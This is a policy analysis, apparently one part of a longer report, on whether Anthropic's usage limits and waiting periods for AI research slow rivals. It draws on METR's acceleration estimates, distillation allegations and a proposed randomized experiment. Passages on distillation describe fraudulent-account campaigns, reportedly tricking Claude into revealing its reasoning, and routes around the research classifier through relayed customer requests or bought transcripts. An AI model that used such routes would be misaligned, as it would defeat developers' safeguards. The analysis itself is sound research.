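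The 80% figure is still a judgment, because nobody ran a version of Anthropic without Claude for comparison. The causes are also hard to separate, even in principle. If Claude helped a researcher find a better training method, both Claude and the method caused the improvement that followed.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so it has little confidence in this finding. The study also doesn't establish whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

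### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence behind them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

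In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is the spillover argument applied to information about research instead of help with it. It is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker reason to withhold an overall figure that nobody could copy, such as the share of progress due to new staff.

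Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It might, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit it together. Members of METR's team also disagreed with one another, although most settled on a figure of about 2. The redactions are therefore not proof of greater acceleration. Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone other than METR read the evidence without giving it to rivals.

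### Anthropic's changing statements

Anthropic's own account changed several times between August and November 2026.

| Date | Source | Statement about the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2, with a higher figure plausible |
| September | System card | No sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI |
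| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might meet its threshold imminently |
| November | Announcement after METR's study | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The threshold here is the one in Anthropic's safety framework for AI dramatically speeding up its research. At first sight, the September statement contradicts METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled. But Anthropic was describing the acceleration due to AI, while METR's figure includes every cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone gives

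1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

With a total of exactly 2, the result is 1.8. Both are below 2, so METR's best guesses are compatible with Anthropic's statement.

A company can make two years' worth of progress in one unusually good year and then slow down, so a careful forecaster might want several more months of data before calling the acceleration "sustained". New data were arriving quickly. Model 4 finished training in September or October, too late to have much influence on the September card but in time for the prospectus.

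The documents also had different purposes. Anthropic used the system card to report what it thought it had established, whereas a company uses a prospectus to warn investors about what might happen and can face legal trouble if it omits a serious risk. Anthropic could therefore honestly say in September that it had not met a threshold and in October that it might do so very soon. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also told investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and make them safe.

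Investors might read this as a promise as well as a warning. Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic therefore has a reason to present recursive self-improvement as close when it sells shares, though it would also benefit from presenting it as distant when reaching a threshold would bring new obligations.

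The August statement is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private report, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

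In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rule that takes effect at exactly 2 gives the company a lot of influence over when it applies, because honest estimates fall on both sides of that number.

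### What Claude writes and what it leads

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In August the company still described Claude's share as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The share of code Claude writes is by itself a poor measure of how much faster research goes. An 80% share could mean that people write as much code as they used to and the company produces five times as much, or that the total hasn't changed and people write a fifth of what they used to. In the second case, the speedup depends on what people do with the time they save. The share also gives a hundred lines of routine testing code more weight than a one-line change that makes training cheaper.

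Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, is a more relevant measure. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models as raters, and outsiders can't check whether a model rates other models' contributions fairly.

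Suppose the ratings are right and the 26% refers to work that would otherwise have taken 26% of the staff's time. Even if Claude did all of it instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times. A twofold acceleration would have to come mostly from Claude helping with the other 74%, or from work that nobody would have done otherwise. This fits what employees told METR, that most of the gain comes from assistance. The index could therefore rise quickly while progress sped up only a little, or the other way round.

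The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work Claude took over first, which was presumably the easiest.

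Anthropic employees give much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't become an equal gain for the whole company.

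Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, progress might only double. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest went no faster, the whole would go about twice as fast. Progress could also double if everyone did 12 times as much work but research depended more on computing power than on labor. For example, if labor's contribution to progress had an exponent of 0.28, progress would be 12^0.28, or about two, times as fast. Neither assumption has direct evidence behind it, but both show that a survey of individuals is a poor measure of the whole company's pace.

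Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for seeming to report a fourfold productivity gain without making clear what it meant, how seriously it took the number or how it had run the survey. The post accepts that a good staff survey would be one of the best available ways to measure the effect of unreleased models. METR (2026) had similar complaints about the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report, including its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work.

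### The developer trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Afterward, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it.

In later experiments with newer tools, METR found signs of a speed-up among some of the original developers and among new recruits. In the table, a speed-up below 1 means AI slowed people down.

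| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. But METR (2026) warns that selection effects make these results very weak evidence about the size of the gain, and that the true speed-up could be much higher among the people and tasks missing from the experiment. People who no longer want to work without AI are unlikely to join a trial that might forbid it, and participants can hold back the tasks for which they most want AI. As AI becomes more useful, this kind of trial becomes more likely to understate its effect.

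The trials are now mainly of historical interest as estimates of speed, because they tested tools much weaker than those of late 2026 and because software maintenance differs from AI research. They are still useful as evidence of the gap between what participants believed and what happened. Participants as a group were wrong about the direction of the effect, which is good reason to doubt the self-reported figure of 12 from Anthropic's staff, though the size of the earlier error doesn't show how far off that figure is.

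METR also ran an AI agent alone on a small set of tasks from the first trial. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, because reviewers look at more than whether the code works. The same gap could affect METR's later estimate for Anthropic, which is based on tasks that a computer can grade.

An agent that can't finish a project alone may still save a researcher a lot of time. Suppose agents did all the engineering for a paper but chose the wrong experiments, and experts rejected the result. The agents would fail a test of autonomous research, but a researcher who chose the experiments herself and left the engineering to them might finish much sooner. Poor results from agents working alone would therefore be compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before.

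### How large the speed-up is

The best-supported estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 is that models improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8, with a corresponding range of 1.24 to 2.6. These figures are much lower than the staff's self-reports and higher than the results of the developer trials. They deserve more weight than either because they come from measuring the resulting models directly, but they depend on a single company, an index it built and evidence that few outsiders have seen. The factor could be near 1 only if METR is wrong about the trend or its main cause. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so even well-informed skeptics might have to raise their estimates.

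The evidence doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of new ideas and people, except by METR's judgment. It also covers Anthropic far better than other developers, and tasks with clear answers far better than choosing research questions. For usage limits, the difference between the newest model and the one before it matters most, but METR compared a company that uses AI heavily with its own past. A customer whose request goes to Opus 4.8, or an Anthropic researcher who waits 14 days for a new model, still has AI and loses only the newer model's advantage over the older one. No published study measures how much of the twofold acceleration comes from that advantage.

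## Whether usage limits slow anyone down

Under a usage limit, users switch to the next best model available to them, which may be an older one from the same developer or a competitor's. How much the limit slows research therefore depends on the gap between the two models, which may be small even if AI as a whole speeds up research a great deal.

### What a limit can cost

Let *s*ₜₒₚ be the speed-up from the restricted model and *s*ₙₑₓₜ the speed-up from the best model still available. In *d* days under the limit, a team does as much research as it could have done in *d* × *s*ₙₑₓₜ days without AI. With the restricted model, the same work would have taken *d* × *s*ₙₑₓₜ / *s*ₜₒₚ days. The limit has therefore cost the team

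*d* × (1 − *s*ₙₑₓₜ / *s*ₜₒₚ)

days of progress. If the two speed-ups are 2.0 and 1.8, a 14-day wait costs a developer 1.4 days, and a lasting ban slows an outsider by 10% for as long as the gap lasts. The numbers are only illustrative, and the table shows how much depends on the second one.

| Speed-up from the next-best model, if the top model gives 2.0 | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait | Slowdown from a lasting ban |
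|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.7 days | 4.5 days | 5% |
| 1.8 | 1.4 days | 9 days | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 days | 22.5 days | 25% |
| 1.0 (no useful AI at all) | 7 days | 45 days | 50% |

The last row is an upper limit. A team that works twice as fast with AI can lose at most half its progress, even if it loses every model. In June, Anthropic judged that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress over a sustained period, so Anthropic would have lost even less progress by waiting for one new model.

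Häggström estimated that the 14-day rule would delay progress by 84 days over six generations, assuming that all progress stops during each wait. If progress slowed by only 10% during each wait, the delay would be 8.4 days. At that rate, if Anthropic trained four qualifying models a year, the rule would set it back 5.6 days a year. Waits of 60 days would set it back 24 days a year. Waits of 90 days would set it back 36 days, even though they would fill almost the whole year.

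A limit that restricts only some requests slows customers less than one that restricts all of them. Suppose 30% of a customer's research time goes to work that triggers the limit on Fable 5, and the fallback does that work at 90% of the speed. Each project then takes 0.7 + 0.3/0.9 = 1.033 times as long, so the customer is about 3% slower. If only 3% of the time goes to such work, the slowdown is about 0.3%.

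The formula leaves out two things that could make the loss larger. First, lost research delays the next model, which would have sped up later research. Second, some tasks may be possible only with the top model. According to Anthropic's system card, METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model METR had tested could solve. The next-best model might help little with those tasks.

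Bottlenecks elsewhere in the research process can reduce the effect of usage limits. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and that staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. If a stronger model mostly lengthens the queue for review, replacing it with a weaker one slows research less than the gap in their test scores suggests.

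### The gap between Claude models

The best public comparison between a top model and its fallback comes from the training-speed task, Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up training code. Anthropic reran the task in June 2026 after finding that the processor had varied between runs, which distorted earlier results. The new runs used fixed hardware and about 30 trials for each model. Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of 61-fold, compared with the roughly 52-fold Anthropic had previously reported.

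| Model | Average speedup of the code | Number of times the model halved the training time |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5 at release | 33 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 51 | 5.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 61 | 5.9 |
| Mythos 5 | 70 | 6.1 |

If the original code took 100 minutes to run, the Opus 4.8 version would take 3.1 minutes and the Mythos 5 version 1.4. The gap can be seen as large because the Mythos 5 code runs about twice as fast, or as modest because Opus 4.8 achieves five of the six halvings of the running time. These comparisons don't measure *s*ₙₑₓₜ / *s*ₜₒₚ, because research involves much more than tuning code.

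The fallback, Opus 4.8, also did worse than the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one more round of improvements and judged the result good enough, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A customer could probably close part of the gap by telling Opus 4.8 to keep going.

If Anthropic had adopted its 14-day waiting rule before it trained Mythos 5, its capability researchers would have spent the two weeks with Mythos Preview, whose code in this task was only about 13% slower than Mythos 5's. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9. By Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% more research productivity per index point, the researchers would have been about 23% more productive with Mythos 5, so the wait would have set their work back by 2.6 days.

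That estimate is very rough. The 9% figure was uncertain and refers to a different version of the index. The confidence intervals for the two models also overlap, so the real difference could be close to zero. Limited computing power would make the effect on AI progress smaller than the effect on productivity. Still, the calculation suggests that the wait delayed AI progress by days rather than weeks.

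Older models are much further behind. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, managed a 16-fold speedup, compared with 70-fold for Mythos 5 seven months later. Models have also become better at choosing what to do next. In Anthropic's test of next steps after a researcher's detour, Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview five months later. A limit that left users with half-year-old models would slow them down considerably more than the limit on Fable 5 does.

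### Rivals and open-weight models

For many users the next-best model comes from another company. If a competitor sells a model that is equally good at AI research, *s*ₙₑₓₜ equals *s*ₜₒₚ and the limit doesn't slow these users, apart from the trouble of switching. This will be true some of the time if the leading company changes over time. An outsider who is slowed by 10% while Anthropic is ahead, and not at all while a rival is, would be slowed by 5% on average if Anthropic led half the time.

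The lag between the best model and the alternatives matters more when AI improves faster. Suppose the speed-up from using the best model rises steadily from 1.2 to 2.0 over a year. At the end of that year, a model three months behind gives a speed-up of 1.8, which is 10% lower, and a model nine months behind gives 1.4, which is 30% lower.

If Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers are right, a limit by one American company would leave users with AI tools at most a few months less advanced. If all the leading American companies adopted the limit, users would have to use a Chinese or open-weight model, which might be as much as six to twelve months behind. But these estimates describe general capability, and a model that is close behind on general tests can be much further behind on a long engineering project.

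A wider gap between open-weight models and the frontier after June 2026 would be weak evidence that the limit on Fable 5 had caused it. A 3% slowdown over six months adds up to less than six days, far too little to detect by comparing models released weeks or months apart. Even a 10% slowdown would add only 18 days.

Several other factors would also affect the lag. Anthropic introduced its distillation classifier at the same time as its limit on AI research, so a longer lag could be due to either. Anthropic's own progress had already accelerated by then, which would lengthen the lag even if every outsider worked at the usual pace. Changes in chip supply could lengthen or shorten it. Data that a developer had collected from Claude before June could improve models it released months later, hiding a real effect.

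The measurement would also depend on release dates. Anthropic withheld Mythos from February to June and paused general releases of new frontier models in November. During such a pause, open-weight models can catch up with the best model on sale while falling further behind the company's best internal model.

### Do the limits bind?

Claude has never been officially available in China, but developers there have long used it through intermediaries. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, quotes Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who thought Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible now" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own model development. His view is plausible because the classifier examines the request itself. An intermediary can disguise who is asking, but a question about a pretraining pipeline looks the same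 wherever it comes from.

Kyle Chan's statement was a prediction made in the week of the release, and it covered only Anthropic's latest model. Even if he was right, a developer that lost access to Fable 5 could send the same question to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, and its research would slow only to the extent that the substitute was less useful.

The limit may have affected at least one firm, SemiAnalysis, which studies the AI industry. According to an early report in The Next Web, SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference, which means running trained models on graphics chips. The limit was still hidden at the time, so the firm could only guess at the cause. If it guessed right, the limit affected a research firm rather than the kind of careless rival that the spillover argument is about.

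Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, used a Fable or Mythos-class model. The others used weaker Claude models. This hints that the new safeguards kept most bad actors away, but Fable 5 was on general sale for only about nine weeks of that period and cost twice as much as Opus. Anthropic could also report only the cases it caught.

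### Distillation despite the bans

Anthropic's allegations about distillation are evidence of how well older bans worked. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This would have broken its terms of service and its regional restrictions.

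A larger accusation followed in June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) reports that Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send, so a developer that looked at each account separately could easily miss such a campaign.

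By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) relays a figure of 151 million exchanges for one Alibaba operation aimed at Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The June and September figures may cover different periods or operations, so adding them together would be wrong.

American agencies have made similar claims. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' AI development strategy.

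The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer Reuters in February, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* also found no public response from any of the three. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, by 25 June. Silence doesn't confirm the allegations, and a company might have legal reasons for it.

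In the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributes the allegations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and points out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic also calls distillation widely used and legitimate, but objects to using it through fraudulent accounts to copy a competitor's model.

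In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert writes that Anthropic's claims are "not transparent enough" to be fully believable, and that the company hasn't explained why it can't stop the behavior. He guesses that the campaigns trick Claude into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models, and that Anthropic couldn't fully prevent this without making Claude less intelligent. His doubts carry more weight because he has no obvious reason to defend Chinese companies, although he builds open models himself. Anthropic also had a political purpose in writing to the senators, since it asked Congress to penalize the companies and close loopholes in chip export controls.

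Most of the allegations concern models without the Fable 5 limit. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described in June ended four days before Fable 5 went on sale. Even if every allegation is true, the cases show that contracts and regional bans do a poor job of preventing prohibited use, but not that classifiers do.

ClawBeat describes developers that secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude or bought transcripts from resellers, which suggests two ways around a classifier. A request for help with a spreadsheet has nothing to do with frontier model development, but a rival can still train on the answer. The classifier for AI research would not flag that request, so detecting the pattern would be left to the separate distillation classifier. A rival that buys transcripts sends no requests to Anthropic itself.

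The number of exchanges doesn't show how much faster a rival progressed, but one detail in Babu's report suggests that access to the newest model was valuable. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This makes sense for distillation, because the rival copies whatever the model can do. The gap between two models may matter less to an engineer who only wants help fixing a training run.

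### The suspension of June 2026

A US government order, issued for reasons other than AI research, accidentally created something like an experiment that lasted almost three weeks. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the unpublished order required the company to suspend access for anyone who wasn't a US national. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* says that the government was worried about a possible way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

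The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) reproduced a notice in which Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

None of these accounts measures the suspension's effect on AI research, and that effect would be difficult to measure. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, so customers lost only Fable 5's advantage over it. If losing that advantage slowed research by 10%, 19 days without Fable 5 would have set it back by 1.9 days. Research projects take months and produce results at irregular intervals, so a setback of that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary delays.

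Anthropic also cut off every customer at once, which left no good comparison group. Few customers could have come to depend on the model in three days. The first to try it were probably the most enthusiastic users, so comparing them with everyone else would mix the effect of the model with differences between the two groups.

Another problem is that the suspension changed little for frontier model development. Requests about that work already went to Opus 4.8 before 12 June, or were supposed to once Anthropic had replaced the hidden limit. Instead, the suspension took Fable 5 away from people whose requests had not triggered the limit, such as researchers studying small models. At best, the episode could show how much a broader ban would hinder them.

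### Do limits backfire?

Usage limits could backfire. Critics predict that they will drive researchers to rivals and open-weight models, or widen the lead of the company that imposes them.

Lambert wrote on the day of the release that Anthropic's actions had "galvanized a unanimous motivation and concern" among his peers who build open models. He shared that feeling, and his account is evidence of how they felt, but it doesn't show that anyone moved to another model or that open models improved faster. Lambert also mentions Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as part of a rally around American open models, but Nvidia released it the week before Fable 5, so the limit can't have caused it. The Next Web reports that American companies are increasingly turning to DeepSeek, but for its low price.

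Some researchers reported avoiding Fable 5 because they feared triggering its safeguards. That is an observed drawback, but it doesn't show that the limits speed up a dangerous rival. If a researcher switches to an equally good model from another company, the limit is useless, but it backfires only if the switch also helps someone it was meant to slow down.

Suppose careless developers employ 1,000 researchers and a usage limit slows them by 3%, which is like losing 30 people. If the limit also leads others to publish open tools that make those researchers 5% faster, they end up about 2% faster overall. This could happen, but only if the people who built the tools wouldn't have done so anyway. Many already had strong reasons to build them, including price and independence from American companies.

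The prediction about the leader's advantage is easier to defend, because part of it follows from the design of the limit. If Anthropic's staff work at full speed while an outsider is 10% slower, the outsider falls 36 days further behind in a year, or about 11 days if it is 3% slower. Whether this counts as backfiring depends on the outsider. Supporters of the spillover argument want a careless rival to fall behind, but the same limit may also slow a careful rival or a university.

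Anthropic's progress since June is not enough to determine how large this effect has been. The company has been improving its models faster, but this began in late 2025, before the limit existed. Extra sales of Fable 5 could also have paid for more research, but the limit might have driven some customers away.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that one company pausing alone would change who the front-runner is but accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. A long pause might change the front-runner, but with a 10% gap between models, the 14-day waiting period would slow Anthropic by less than a week a year, which is too little to lose a lead of several months.

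Cooperation between companies would make limits harder to avoid. Music Business Worldwide cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. That agreement doesn't restrict ordinary help with AI research. If the three companies jointly restricted such help, customers would have to use weaker models, and the limits would slow them more. A joint restriction would also strengthen the incentive to build open alternatives and leave academics with fewer providers to choose from.

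### An experiment that could measure the gap

The missing number is how much longer the same research takes with the next-best model. An experiment could measure it by assigning the same set of research tasks at random to researchers with different models:

- One group uses the top model without the limit on AI research.
- Another uses the model as customers get it, with the classifier and the fallback.
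- A third uses the best model from a rival company.

A fourth group using the developer's previous model would show how much a waiting period slows researchers down. A group using open-weight models would show what happens if every leading company adopts the limit.

Half the tasks should be capability research, such as reducing the computing power needed to train a small model to a given score, or making a training run work across many chips. The other half should be safety research, such as building a monitor that detects sabotage, or making a model less sycophantic without making it refuse harmless requests. The organizers would set a quality standard for each task in advance, and graders who didn't know which model the researcher had used would decide when the work met it. Every group would need the same computing budget, and nobody should do the same task twice, because the second attempt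 would be easier.

All the groups would have a capable AI system, which should reduce the selection effects that weakened METR's later developer trials.

The experiment would have to be large. Research tasks vary greatly in length, even when experts try to choose similar ones. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time taken, and δ the difference between two groups in the average logarithm. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

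15.7 × σ² / δ²

tasks. If σ is 0.6 and the weaker model works at 90% of the speed, so that δ is 0.105, each group needs about 510 tasks. Three groups and two kinds of research would require roughly 3,060. METR's first developer trial had 246. If the weaker model worked at 80% of the speed, about 115 tasks per group would be enough.

AI agents working alone could complete many more tasks at lower cost, much as Anthropic ran about 30 trials per model on its training-speed task. But these runs would leave out the researcher who notices that a model has stopped too early and tells it to continue. A sensible plan would use agents to find the tasks where the models differ most, then test people on a representative sample of tasks, including some where the models barely differ.

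Anthropic would need to give the organizers unrestricted access, and an outside group should choose the tasks and analyze the results. The organizers could publish the times but not any new training methods, so that careless developers don't get the help the limit is meant to withhold. They should also record which requests triggered the classifier. To see how much of the loss people can avoid in practice, they should let some researchers in the fallback group switch to any other model.

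Short tasks can't measure everything that affects AI progress. A better model might help most with choosing a research direction, where the benefits appear months later, or it might produce ideas faster than the available chips can test them. A smaller trial could give whole teams different models and a fixed computing budget for six months, but with so few teams it would detect only large differences.

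If the results showed that people worked as fast with the rival's model as with the top one, a limit by a single company would do almost nothing to slow its customers, however accurate the classifier. If the fallback slowed capability work by 20% and safety work by 2%, the limit would be well targeted among the people it affects. If those figures were reversed, there would be a strong reason to exempt safety researchers or drop the limit.
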